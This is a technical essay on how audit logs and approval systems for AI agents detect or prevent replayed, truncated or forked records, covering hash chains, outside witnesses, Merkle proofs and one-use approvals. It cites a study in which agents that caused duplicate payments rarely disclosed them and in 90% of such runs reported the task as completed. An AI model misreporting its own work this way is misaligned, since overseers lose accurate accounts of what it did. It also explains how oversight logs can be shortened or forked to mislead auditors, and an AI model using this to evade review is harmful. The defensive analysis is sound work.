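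A record copied into a hash chain has the wrong link to the record before it, wherever someone inserts it. To avoid this, an attacker needs to copy the earlier records too, all the way back to the start of the session. Sharif adds a different exception, "unless the entire chain from that point is also replayed", but copying the later records wouldn't help because the first copied record would still follow the wrong one.

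The verifier can detect some replays by checking that timestamps are in order. The payment record has a timestamp of 0.320 seconds, and the closing record has 1.210. If a copy of the payment record appeared after the closing record, the verifier would notice that its timestamp was earlier than the one before it. But a copy placed directly after the original would pass this check, because the draft allows consecutive records to have the same timestamp.

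A timestamp token is a time-stamping authority's signed statement that certain data existed at a certain time. An exact copy of a record keeps both the original time and the original token, so they still match. Sharif is therefore wrong to say that a replayed record's token wouldn't match the claimed time of the event. The token does help against a signer who gives a new record a false date. It adds about 50 to 200 milliseconds per record, and the Acme example doesn't use it.

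| What someone replays | Nonces within the session | Hash chain | Time order | Timestamp token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment record, directly after the original | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The payment record, after the closing record | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Yesterday's "clear" record, inserted in today's session | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| The whole session, presented as a second session | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

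For signed records in a complete session, the chain catches everything that the other three defences catch. Nonces are more useful to a verifier who receives records without the rest of the log.

A copied session passes every check that Sharif requires within a session. Its first record has no link, its links and times are in order, and each nonce appears once. An accounting program that checks each session and adds up the payments would count £1,000. A verifier could detect the copy by comparing session identifiers or nonces across sessions, but it would need both sessions or a list of those it has already seen.

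### What the chain cannot show

#### The first record

The first record contains no link, so it can also pass as a complete log. In Sahu's example, someone could present line 1 alone, and it would pass all six steps. The auditor would see that the gate required approval and find no record that alice gave it.

Sahu's records do not include a log identifier, so an auditor cannot tell which log a first record belongs to. Schneier and Kelsey's machine handles this by registering each new log with a trusted computer before relying on that log. K-Veritas puts the session's identity and start time in the first record, and its server signs them.

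Formats that frequently start new chains create a larger number of complete chains for an attacker to copy. Sharif's format starts one for every session, even one as short as Acme's. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, describes a logging tool for coding agents that keeps one chain per agent per day. Sahu recommends one log per signer and sets no limit on its length.

#### A missing end

Each record depends on earlier records but not on later ones, so anyone can delete the latest records, without a key or any recomputation, and leave a valid, shorter chain. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) credits Ma and Tsudik with naming this the truncation attack.

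Zhou tested it by deleting the newest entries from a log and running the tool's own verification command, which reported that the log was intact. Negi and Beshane (2026) report that the function that checks the audit log in *PerceptFence*, a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, accepts a shortened log and even an empty one. Read literally, Sahu's procedure also accepts an empty log, because it runs once per line and an empty file has no lines to fail.

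A rollback works for the same reason, since the old version is the current log without its latest records. *RecHash* (2026), which describes a scheme for authenticating a series of messages, makes the general point that hash links alone do not establish which version of a history is authoritative. The verifier also needs a trusted starting point and a rule for choosing between versions.

A closing record helps reveal a shortened log if every log is supposed to have one. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine writes the closing record and then destroys its key, so an attacker who arrives later cannot cut the log short and write a new ending. Sharif recommends a closing record but does not require one, and the gateway keeps its key for the next session.

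Hardware can prevent the deletion itself. Schneier and Kelsey mention write-once disks and paper printouts, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. An outside auditor would have to examine the original disk, since a copy could leave out the last records.

To detect truncation, the auditor needs to know how long the log should be. Sahu says that deployments that need to detect it must provide a signed statement of the log's length and chain head (the hash of its latest record). He leaves this statement out of the basic format because some deployments have nowhere outside to store it. This is the weakest part of the offline argument. The auditor already has to get the signer's public key through a separate channel, and the same channel could sometimes carry a recent chain head.

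#### Parallel writers

If two processes add to the same log at the same moment, both may read record 5 and each write a new record containing record 5's hash. Either new record would be valid directly after record 5, but only one can be there, so the verifier reports a broken chain even though nobody has done anything wrong. Restoring a logging machine from a backup can have a similar effect, because the machine continues from an old record that already has a successor.

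Zhou prevents such accidents with a lock that lets only one process write at a time. In a test with 20 parallel processes, all 20 entries formed a single valid chain. Sharif forbids branches within a session, so an agent that splits into parallel tasks must start a separate session for each. Keita and Homan instead record several agents in one log and name the agent and any parent agent in each entry, so a reader can tell which agent started another.

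Accidental duplicates, such as a batch of records sent to storage twice, also cause alarms. The verifier reports a break where the second copy begins. An auditor can remove the repeated lines and confirm that the rest of the log verifies, but this doesn't show whether the repeat was an accident.

#### The missing sequence number

Sahu's records have no position numbers, and the draft lists adding them as an open question. Suppose the verifier finds a break after record 5. Someone may have deleted record 6, or two writers may each have produced a record 6. The verifier can't tell which happened from the links alone. With signed numbers, the deletion would appear as 5, 7 and the clash as 5, 6, 6. Numbers would also let an auditor with only a few loose records put them in order.

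AuditWeave includes each record's position in its hash. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on controlling agents that run in long loops, does the same with a secret key, so an intruder without the key cannot renumber the records. Neither approach reveals whether records are missing from the end, because a log numbered 1 to 350 looks complete even if there was once a record 351. *Safety Does Not Compose* uses a saved checkpoint to detect such gaps, but this does not cover records added after the latest checkpoint.

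### Someone has to run the check

A hash chain can reveal a replayed record but can't prevent the replay. Schneier and Kelsey say their own system detects manipulation "after the fact". Until someone verifies the log, a copied record can mislead readers as if there were no chain. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires an alert to the operator within an hour of a break in the chain, so a program must check the log at least hourly.

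Regular checking takes little computing time. Sharif gives times of about 0.1 milliseconds to put a record in canonical form and 0.01 milliseconds to hash it. For an agent that writes 10,000 records a day, that is just over a second of computing per day, plus the time to verify any signatures. A verifier has to check the full chain from the first record once, after which Sharif allows it to check only the latest records.

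The verifier also has to be correct. Zhou's tool issues signed receipts that repeat some details from the log, and its verifier initially didn't check all of those details against the log. In a test of 13 cases, the verifier accepted five validly signed receipts that contradicted the log, for example by giving a different decision. After Zhou added the missing checks, the verifier gave the right answer in all 13 cases. Sahu lists four verifier implementations, including one that runs in a web browser, and an auditor who distrusts all of them can write another from the draft.

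The chain covers only what is in the log. If someone sends Acme's signed approval straight to the payment service a second time, the service can't use the hash link to detect the replay because it has no log to check the link against. The request bypasses the gateway, so the gateway doesn't record it. The log still verifies, with one approval and one payment, and the second payment appears only on the bank statement.

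## The case for an index or witness kept outside the log

Suppose an auditor asks Acme for its log and receives a valid chain that ends at record 340. Acme may have written ten more records and left them out. The auditor can't tell from the file, because the same file was the complete, current log when the gateway wrote record 340. Its bytes haven't changed since, so any check of the file alone gives the same result now as it did then.

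If two auditors each receive a copy of the same session log, neither can tell from the log alone that the other copy exists. To find out whether a log is the latest version, or the only one, an auditor has to compare it with information from outside the log.

A hash chain without signatures needs an external index or witness even more, because whoever controls the file can recompute its hashes. *CLQT* (2026), which describes a benchmark for agents that manage investments, acknowledges that its own log has this weakness.

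### What an index finds and what a witness finds

An external index reveals repeats by listing the records, identifiers or digests that someone has already seen. A witness is a party outside the log that keeps or countersigns chain heads, which reveals rollbacks, missing endings and forks. In a fork, different parties see different valid continuations of the same log. For example, Acme might show its bank a log that contains the £500 payment and show its insurer a log with a different record in that place.

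| What someone does | Index of record digests | Witness holding chain heads |
|---|---|---|
| Presents a whole session as a second session | Found | Missed, unless the witness compares heads across sessions |
| Gives one approval to two departments | Found, if both use the index | Missed |
| Shows an old or shortened log as the current one | Missed | Found, if the witness has saved a later head |
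| Shows two readers different continuations | Missed | Found, once someone compares the heads |

An index lookup starts from the records the reader has, so it doesn't reveal a missing one. A witness stores only a hash and a count, which don't identify the records they cover. But a witness needs much less storage than an index, about 40 bytes for each saved head, however long the log is.

### An index lookup, step by step

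Suppose Acme's accountants keep an index and check it before they count a payment. They must first choose a key, the value that the index stores for each record. Sahu's `step_id` is short, but two logs may use the same one, so the key would also need to include the signer and the log. A SHA-256 digest of the record avoids such clashes.

The accountants should compute the digest from the canonical signed bytes, not the stored line. Otherwise, an attacker could change a copy's digest by adding a space or an unsigned field. Brömme (2026) warns in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* of an accidental version of this problem, in which two systems are assumed to have recorded the same event but have hashed different bytes.

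The index should cover all Acme's sessions so that it can detect a "clear" result copied from an earlier session. If Acme's bank also relies on these records, the bank needs access to the same index, or someone could present the same record once to Acme and once to the bank.

The accountants also have to decide how long to keep the entries. If they delete digests after a year, a copy of a thirteen-month-old record will look new. They can prevent this by refusing to count any record whose signed timestamp is more than a year old. A year of digests takes little space. At 10,000 records a day, 3.65 million digests of 32 bytes each take up about 117 MB, plus whatever the database adds.

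For each record, the program checks the signature, computes the digest and looks it up in the index. If the digest is absent, the program inserts it and counts the payment; otherwise, it flags the record. Lookup and insertion have to happen as a single step, or two copies that arrive together may both pass before the program inserts their digest.

An index that stores only digests would produce false alarms at the next audit. If an auditor read the whole log in March and again in April, the program would flag every March record as a duplicate. The index therefore needs to store which log each record first appeared in and at what position, so that the program flags a record only when it appears somewhere new. The location adds 16 bytes per record, which brings the year's index to about 175 MB.

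The location also helps an investigator recognise a batch that a forwarding program sent twice. The index only holds the order of arrival, so it doesn't show which of two matching records is the original. If an attacker submits a copy before the original arrives, the original will look like the repeat.

### Sello's rule for duplicate receipts

Comparing digests finds exact copies, but not a new record in which a signer describes an old event. Figuera deals with this case in Sello, where the service that receives an agent's call signs the record. The service encrypts the details so that only the agent's owner can read them and publishes the result in a public log. The owner later searches the log for the hash of the agent's access token.

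A dishonest service could encrypt and sign an old event again. The encryption uses fresh random values each time, so the new receipt has different bytes and a digest lookup would miss it. Sello therefore has the owner compare six values:

- the identifier of the service's key
- the hash of the agent's token
- the time, cut to the whole second
- the type of action
- the hash of the input
- the hash of the output

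The owner treats receipts that share all six values as one event. One of these values is the time, with fractions of a second dropped. If a payment service issues a receipt for 14:00:00.320, an otherwise identical receipt for 14:00:00.900 merges with it, but one for 14:00:01.000 doesn't. The service sets the time itself, so it can make an event count twice by issuing another receipt with a time in a different second.

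Figuera instead says that the rule misses replays "at higher temporal resolution than seconds". But as he defines the six values, repeats within the same second are the ones the rule catches.

The rule can also merge two real events. If an agent requests the same price from a service twice in one second and gets the same answer, the owner sees only one call. Two intended payments of £500 would usually stay separate, because each reply should contain its own payment reference, which changes the output hash. But if the service replies only "success" and the requests contain no identifier, two such payments in the same second appear as one.

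Any choice of key involves a compromise between missed repeats and false matches.

| Key | New record of an old event, from the same signer | Two intended, identical actions |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the signed bytes | Missed | Kept apart, if their identifiers or times differ |
| Signer, log and record identifier | Missed, if the signer picks a new identifier | Kept apart |
| Sello's six values | Found only if the time is in the same second | Merged if they share a second, an input and an output |
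| Type of action, input and output, without the time | Found | Treated as a repeat |

All four keys find an exact copy. A digest works best against outsiders who copy records, because it produces almost no false matches. A reader who suspects the signer needs a key based on the content, and should investigate each match.

The time that Sello's log adds to each entry is another clue, because the service can't backdate it. Figuera uses this time to decide whether a key was still valid when the receipt entered the log. An owner could also use it to spot a receipt that claims to be from March but reached the log in June. A slow upload could cause the same delay, so this too would need investigation.

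### Checking a log against a saved head

Zorz describes a witness that periodically stores the number of records and the hash at the head of the chain. Suppose a witness saves these on Monday, when Acme's log has 350 records, and an auditor receives the log on Tuesday. If the log has fewer than 350 records, someone has shortened it or supplied an old version. Otherwise, the auditor hashes record 350 and compares the result with the saved head. If they match, the first 350 records have not changed since Monday, and if they differ, someone has rewritten or forked the log.

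As with any checkpoint, the records that Acme writes after Monday's visit have no such protection until the next one.

Abak adds to these two values in AIREP's signed head claim, which contains the chain's identity, the sequence number and digest of its head, its length, and the time of witnessing. The signed identity stops anyone from passing off the claim as one about a different log, and the signed time lets a reader reject an old claim. If someone presented only the first four records of the £500 session, a recent claim giving a length of six would expose the omission.

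A record reaches AIREP's highest level, "Witnessed", only if the verifier also accepts the author's key and its policy explicitly accepts the witness as independent. The witness must have a different identity and key from the author, but Abak notes that different keys are not enough because one party can control several.

The system in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) leaves no interval between visits. After each record, the provider's software signs the new count and chain hash and sends them to the user's client program, which acts as the witness. The chain hash follows this rule:

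`h(n) = H(h(n−1), H(record n))`

The client keeps the new checkpoint only if the signature matches the session's key, the count is exactly one higher than the last, and the hash extends the last one. Before each tool call, the provider's software also signs a checkpoint announcing the call and waits for the client to store it before running the call. The user then has signed evidence of the call even if the provider never writes its record. The drawback is that the client must respond before every tool call. Using a signed checkpoint when filing with the system's blockchain contract also raises the fee from 303,000 to 357,000 units of gas, the blockchain's measure of computing work.

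In *Agent Authenticator*, every service the agent logs in to can act as a witness. The component that signs the agent's login messages includes the current chain head in each one. If an agent contacts a code host and then a package registry, both receive a head. Someone who later shortens or rewrites the log on the developer's machine would also have to change the heads held by those two services. The component also periodically registers heads with an outside log and sends a signed heartbeat so that others can notice if it stops.

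This spreads the evidence widely with little overhead, but nobody has built the full system. The paper's checks for a service don't include storing the head or comparing it with an earlier one, and its list of the fields that the component signs doesn't mention the head. If the signature doesn't cover the head, the log's owner could later deny having sent it.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

In a hash chain, proving that today's latest hash covers January's first record requires data from every record in between. A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. To build one, a computer hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root.

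An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, give an example with eight records and a proof for the last one. The proof contains three hashes, and the verifier works upward:

1. Hash record 8 and combine the result with the hash of record 7.
2. Combine that result with the hash that covers records 5 and 6.
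3. Combine that result with the hash that covers records 1 to 4, and compare it with the root.

An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the number of records doubles. A tree with 22 levels can hold about 4.2 million records, so proving that one record is among Acme's 3.65 million takes about 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains all the records of an earlier one in the same order. Suppose a reader saved the root when the tree had six records, and the tree now has eight. The log keeper sends three hashes, covering records 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The reader combines the hashes for 1–4 and 5–6, which must give the saved root. The reader then combines the hashes for 5–6 and 7–8, and combines the hash for 1–4 with the result, which must give the new root. Because both calculations use the same hashes for the first six records, nobody can have changed those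 records since the reader saved the root.

Neither proof shows that a record appears only once. If the same record is at positions 5 and 9, the log keeper can give a valid inclusion proof for each.

### Transparency services

The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Anyone can monitor the logs for wrongly issued certificates. The log's keeper gives the submitter a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen it can later ask for an inclusion proof. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), failure to provide one is evidence that the log isn't operating correctly. In the document's final text, a single request returns both an inclusion proof and the matching consistency proof.

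The SCITT architecture, by Birkholz and colleagues, extends this idea to signed statements of any kind, though its examples all concern software. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a standards-track document with IETF consensus, so it has a much firmer status than the individual drafts on agent records.

A SCITT transparency service checks a statement's signature, applies its published registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt is the service's signed proof of registration, not the action record itself. Auditors can verify the receipt without contacting the service, so they can confirm that a record entered the log even from an isolated network. They can't tell from an old receipt what entered the log afterwards.

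The architecture requires that nobody can change, delete or reorder entries, and that everyone with access sees the same sequence. It can't force anyone to register a statement. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise readers to reject statements that have no receipt from a service they trust.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the SCITT architecture to AI agents. The company that runs the agent signs a record of each significant action, and an independent "evidence custodian" runs the transparency service. Each agent has its own chain of numbered records. The custodian must reject a record that has the wrong number or previous hash, or that arrives more than 300 seconds after its capture.

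The custodian refuses a copied record because its number is old, so Emirdag says the design prevents replay attacks. The claim holds when someone tries to register a record again in the same chain and the custodian is honest. It doesn't cover a payment service that accepts the signed record without asking the custodian, or a company that signs two records for one action.

Emirdag's custodian uses a hash chain instead of a Merkle tree, and the draft says this gives the same structural guarantee as an inclusion proof. However, a reader who wants to recompute the proof needs much more data than with a Merkle tree. Each step needs a 32-byte content hash and an 8-byte time, so linking the first of 3.65 million records to the latest head would take about 146 MB. A reader who trusts the custodian's signature on the receipt can skip this calculation. The April version of the draft expired on 15 October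 2026.

### What happens to a second copy

Registering a record outside the log doesn't guarantee that anyone will reject a duplicate. Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026), in *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, put replay attacks out of scope. They reason that a statement is meant to be permanent, so making it twice "should not lead to any particular issues". They do note that "it is raining" may be true when first submitted and false when resubmitted, and they require a signed timestamp where time matters.

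Allowing the same statement to be registered twice is sensible for a statement such as "version 2 passed the security scan", because the second registration doesn't affect whether it is true. It works less well for a record of a £500 payment, because a reader who adds up the records may count the payment twice. The draft defines no error for duplicates, although a service can refuse them under its own policy. The architecture also explicitly allows someone to register one statement with several services, so a receipt from one service can't prove that the statement hasn't been used before.

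Existing logs vary in how they treat duplicates. Lokhande (2025) reported in *Cloudflare Nimbus CT log* that one certificate appeared at positions 66,555,937 and 66,556,141 of the same log. Luke Valenta replied that the log's removal of duplicates "isn't perfect" and that this behaviour was expected.

Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, treats duplicates as an error. The client code in Debian's *rekor.go* handles that error, though it should not occur in ordinary use because each upload contains a timestamp. A proposed change to the signing tool cosign, *Fix idempotency error with signing* on GitHub, would make the client fetch the existing entry when the error occurs.

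| Design | Result of submitting an exact copy |
|---|---|
| SCITT architecture and API | Depends on the service's policy |
| Emirdag's agent profile | The custodian must reject it |
| Rekor | The client gets an error and can fetch the first entry |
| Cloudflare's Nimbus log | The log may list it twice |
| Sello | The owner merges the copies when reading them |
| AIREP | References to the repeated identifier become "indeterminate" |
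| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | The client refuses a checkpoint whose count hasn't risen by one |

AIREP's result is the most cautious. Abak doesn't use arrival order to determine which record is genuine, so when there is a duplicate, it leaves that decision to a person.

Rejecting every duplicate can cause problems with honest retries. If Emirdag's custodian stores a record but its reply gets lost, the company will send the record again with a number that is now out of date. The draft gives each record a unique identifier to help with such retries, but doesn't specify whether the custodian should check the identifier or the number first. If it checks the identifier first, it can return the original receipt, but if it checks the number first, it will report an error for a record it has already stored.

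### Incomplete, unavailable and dishonest outside records

A lookup that finds nothing may mean that the record is new, or that the index is missing an entry. Figuera gives the example of a log operator who returns ten matching receipts when there are twenty. All ten pass every check, and the owner has no sign that the others exist. The operator might be hiding the other ten, but it's also possible that the owner searched the wrong log or that the log's search function doesn't cover the right field. Rekor, for instance, may need extra infrastructure before anyone can search it by Sello's token hash.

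Figuera suggests three remedies. The operator could sign a statement that the results are complete for a log of a given size. The owner could download the whole log and search it directly. A Sello receipt is 467 bytes, so a year of Acme's receipts would take up about 1.7 GB, but a public log also contains everyone else's. Services could also send each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding it would require all their operators to cooperate.

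A positive answer from an index is easier to verify than a negative one. An operator who claims to have seen a record before can produce the earlier entry and an inclusion proof. One way to prove that a record is absent is to keep all digests in sorted order and show two adjacent ones that the record's digest would fall between. The SCITT architecture allows proofs of absence but doesn't require them, so a verifier may have to trust the operator's claim that a record hasn't been seen before.

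An index or witness may also be unreachable. An auditor can save the lookups for later, which delays any alarm. A service that uses Sello can likewise answer the agent first and send the receipt to the log in the background. The record is missing from the log until the upload finishes, and it stays missing if the upload fails. The API draft by Birkholz and colleagues therefore requires clients that need to detect lost registrations to check that their receipts arrive.

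A dishonest witness can sign one head for the bank and a conflicting head for the insurer. Abak acknowledges that AIREP's "Witnessed" level can't detect this by itself. If the bank and the insurer compare what they received, two signed claims with the same chain and length but different digests prove that the witness signed conflicting histories. Without that comparison, the conflicting histories can persist indefinitely. Emirdag concedes that a company and its custodian can together fabricate or suppress records without being detected by anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts.

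Witnesses are more useful when they have opposing interests. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a log for teams of robots and software agents in which a recorder signs a Merkle root at the end of each fixed period. The regulator and the companies that made, programmed, operated and insured the machines each keep a copy of that root. After an accident, each of them may want to blame another, so they are unlikely to agree on a false history. Messages from the current period don't have this protection until the period ends.

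### What outside records reveal

An index that covers many services can also expose what people and their agents do. Sello encrypts the details of each action, but anyone reading the public log can see which service signed a receipt and the hash of the agent's token. An observer can group receipts by token hash and count an agent's calls to each service. Someone who holds the token can compute its hash and find all its receipts. Figuera requires tokens with at least 128 bits of randomness, which stops outsiders from guessing them but doesn't stop this grouping. In Emirdag's profile, the agent's identifier, the time and the record number remain visible even without the contents, and together reveal how busy the agent is.

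Hashing doesn't always hide the contents either. Abak warns that an outsider can guess the text behind a digest if there are few possibilities. If an index stored only a hash of the payee's name and the amount, a competitor could hash the names of Acme's likely suppliers with round sums and look for matches. A long random nonce in the hashed bytes prevents this, but it also gives two records of the same event different hashes, so the index can't match them by content.

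Brömme recommends keeping the records in the company's own storage and placing only hashes outside it. For large volumes, the company can publish one Merkle root for each batch. A root reveals very little about the records beneath it, but nobody can look up a record in it. The root can therefore serve as a witness, but finding repeats still requires a list of digests somewhere.

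## The case for refusing the repeat before it takes effect

A reader with an index or a witness can find a repeat that has already happened. If Acme pays a supplier £500 twice, its accountants may notice the second payment a week later and have to ask for it back. The payment service could have avoided this by recognising the second request as a repeat and refusing it.

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, and a refund doesn't erase a payment. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents recover from failed tool calls and counted a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. The agents rarely reported their own repeats, and in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

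Repeats are common even without an attacker. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 282 high-risk actions with uncertain results. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost and 46% after a timeout.

### Why permission checks let repeats through

Access control decides whether an agent may take a given kind of action. Policy enforcement decides whether the rules allow this action now, given details such as the amount, the payee and the time of day. For example, Acme might let its payment agent call the payment service, under a policy that allows payments of up to £1,000 to approved suppliers during office hours.

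An exact copy of an allowed £500 payment passes both checks because it has the same agent, amount and payee, and may arrive only a second later. The copy can get a different result only if a rule depends on what the agent has already done.

Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of control on 282 test workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are published systems that check agents' permissions, and SUDP issues single-use grants for particular operations. The table shows how often each control let an unwanted action through.

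| Control | Unauthorised first action | Same approval used twice | New approval issued for the same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Memory of past use only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Permission check and memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Xu and colleagues propose the design in the last row, so they were testing rivals against their own system. Still, the result for the permission checkers follows from how those checkers work, since they don't record which approvals an agent has used.

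A nonce prevents repeats only of what it covers. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that verifies each message from a user and accepts its nonce only once. Every tool call must cite the user's latest verified message, but several calls can cite the same one. If an agent calls the payment tool twice, both calls will pass unless a rate limit stops the second.

Quotas depend on past actions, so they can block some repeats. In Racioppi's Mandato, a person or organisation signs a mandate that lists the tools an agent may call, the limits on their arguments, and when the mandate is valid. The mandate can also set a quota, such as a maximum total payment. With a quota of £5,000, a £500 payment could go through ten times before the quota blocked it. A quota of £500 would block the first repeat, but it would also block a legitimate payment to another supplier. Acme could make each mandate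 single-use by setting a quota of one call, and sign a separate mandate for each payment.

### A one-use approval, step by step

A one-use approval is a signed permission for one particular action, which the enforcement point accepts only once. For a payment, it could work as follows:

1. The approver signs the action, the payee, the amount, an expiry time and a new random identifier.
2. The agent requests the payment and attaches the approval. The enforcement point compares the signed details with the order it is about to send to the bank.
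3. The enforcement point checks the signature, the approver's key and the expiry time.
4. In one indivisible operation, it checks that the identifier is unused and marks it as spent.
5. It sends the order to the bank.
6. It records the bank's answer.

Step 2 has to use the actual order, because an agent could attach an approval for one payee to a payment for another. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gate that follows this principle. A signed pass approves one exact request, such as uploading a particular file to a particular place. Before the upload, trusted software hashes the file again and rebuilds the description of the request. If anything has changed, the agent needs a new pass.

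The enforcement point should finish its checks before it marks the identifier as used. Otherwise, someone who had seen the identifier could send an invalid request and use up Acme's approval.

Like an index lookup, step 4 must be indivisible, or two copies that arrive together may both pass. FreeBSD's network code once had a similar weakness. The developer fabient notes in *IPsec RFC6479 support for replay window sizes* that the earlier version had no lock on its record of recent packets, "which may lead to replay issues".

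Many databases offer an operation, often called set-if-absent, that stores a value only if it isn't there already and reports whether it succeeded. ZeroGate uses a database transaction that marks the nonce as used, updates any quota and stores a receipt, or does none of these. In Wang's test, eight processes presented the same pass at once, and ZeroGate admitted only one.

An early version of ZeroGate read the clock before waiting for its turn to write to the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still be accepted. Wang fixed this by reading the clock after the wait, and repeated the experiments.

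#### Adding single use to AP2 mandates

The eBay paper *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* proposes similar steps for Google's AP2. The AP2 specification doesn't require the recipient to accept a mandate only once, or to check at the time of payment that the mandate belongs to the merchant involved.

The new verifier adds two checks. It hashes details such as the task, agent and merchant, and compares the result with a signed hash in the mandate. It then stores the nonce with a set-if-absent operation. In simulations, this verifier stopped all of the attacks, while one that followed only the AP2 specification stopped none.

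The published algorithm has a small gap if clocks disagree. It rejects mandates older than a set limit and deletes each nonce after the same length of time. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds and a mandate's timestamp is five seconds ahead of the verifier's clock. If the verifier receives the mandate at once, it deletes the nonce after 60 seconds, but the mandate remains valid for 65. The verifier would accept a copy sent in the last five seconds. Keeping each nonce until its mandate expires would close the gap.

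### What a crash leaves behind

The enforcement point and the bank usually keep separate databases, so no single operation can both mark the approval as used and move the money. The result of a crash depends on which steps the enforcement point had finished.

| Time of the crash | Stored state of the approval | Payments made | Response to a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4 | Unused | None | Pay |
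| After step 4, before step 5 | Spent, no result | None | Refuse |
| After step 5, before step 6 | Spent, no result | None or one | Refuse |
| After step 6 | Spent, with the bank's answer | One, if the bank accepted the order | Return the stored answer |

The stored state is the same in the two middle rows, so after a restart the enforcement point can't determine whether the bank received the order. Refusing the second attempt guarantees that the payment happens at most once, but the supplier may never get paid.

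If the enforcement point sent the payment order before marking the approval as used, a crash between the two steps would leave the approval unmarked, and the next attempt would pay again. A system that retries until it gets an answer performs the action at least once but possibly more often, which is more suitable for a fire alarm than for a payment.

Wang tested a crash between steps 4 and 5 by killing the process after it had stored the receipt. The nonce survived, and the gate refused a second attempt. The test program then completed the upload from a saved copy of the request, which ZeroGate doesn't do automatically. The recovery had to finish before the pass expired, five minutes after it was issued.

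*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a broker, a component that carries out agents' changes to computer systems. After a crash, the broker treats the approval for a change as spent unless it can prove that it never attempted the change. If it can't prove this, the agent must get a new approval. Whoever issues the new approval should first check whether the original change went through, because otherwise the new approval may cause a repeat.

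### Idempotency keys

The bank can resolve this uncertainty if it accepts idempotency keys, which are identifiers that the sender attaches to every attempt at the same action. The recipient carries out the first request with a given key and returns the stored result for any others. The enforcement point could then safely resend the order with the same key after a crash.

Li proves that an agent can't always avoid a double payment by asking the bank whether the payment went through and retrying only if it didn't. Suppose a payment request times out, and the agent checks the list of payments and finds nothing. The request may be lost, or it may still be on its way. If the agent sends another request and the original then arrives, the bank will pay twice.

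Suppose an agent always completes the task within time T when the original request is lost. To do so, it must send a second request within that time. Suppose instead that the original request takes effect after a delay δ, and that new payments take time λ to appear in the list. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent sees the same things in both cases until it sends the second request. It therefore sends one in both cases, which causes a duplicate payment when the original was only delayed.

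Waiting solves the problem if the agent knows the longest possible delay. It can wait that long plus λ, then check the list. But few services publish such a limit, and an agent that guesses too low can still cause a duplicate.

Li tested nine models with six simulated services in 25,930 runs. When a check could reveal what had happened, the strongest models caused duplicates in only 0.5% of runs. The rate rose to 56% when the original request was still on its way. It was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, because the agent saw only an ordinary success and had no reason to investigate.

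Allowing an idempotency key on every action that changed something reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys in 98% of runs. Every remaining duplicate came from an agent that had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it when retrying. When software attached the keys automatically, the share of runs that completed the task without a duplicate rose to 99%.

#### Choosing the key

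A retry and a new action can have the same key if the key is calculated from the action's content. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), tools calculate the key from selected input fields and return the first result for any repeat within a set period, 24 hours by default. This prevents an agent that retries after a timeout from creating two support tickets. But if Acme intends to pay the same supplier £500 twice in one day, the second payment needs a different value in one of those fields, such as the invoice number. A retry after 24 hours would count as a new action.

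*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a key calculated from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a "timestamp bucket", the time rounded to some interval. If the interval is an hour, a payment attempted at 13:59 and retried at 14:01 gets two different keys, so the bank would pay twice. The software could avoid this by storing the first key and reusing it for every retry. For services that don't accept keys, the paper recommends checking whether the action already went through before each retry, but acknowledges that duplicates can still occur in a small window.

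#### New approvals for the same decision

A one-use approval doesn't prevent a repeat if the agent can get another approval. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who approves a $500 transfer once. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation that it succeeded gets lost, so the agent asks again. The approval system issues a new single-use token, and the money moves a second time. Each token was used only once, so SUDP doesn't stop this kind of repeat, the second in the earlier table, though it does stop the first.

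The CapLease design counts uses of the user's confirmation instead of uses of the token. Each confirmation has its own identifier, and the database accepts only one record for each combination of action and confirmation. If the agent repeats the request, it gets the existing record. A second intended transfer requires a new confirmation from the user.

Each record goes through three states:

- "Issued" means that the agent may use the approval.
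- "Prepared" means that an executor has claimed it and is about to act. The database allows only one executor to do this.
- "Committed" means that the recipient has confirmed the action.

The system calculates an idempotency key from the record's identifier, the use number and the tool when it enters the "prepared" state. After a crash, it finds the prepared record and sends the request again with the same key. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes at twelve different points in 12,000 tests and saw no duplicates when the recipient accepted keys. They did see duplicates in a separate test with a recipient that ignored the keys.

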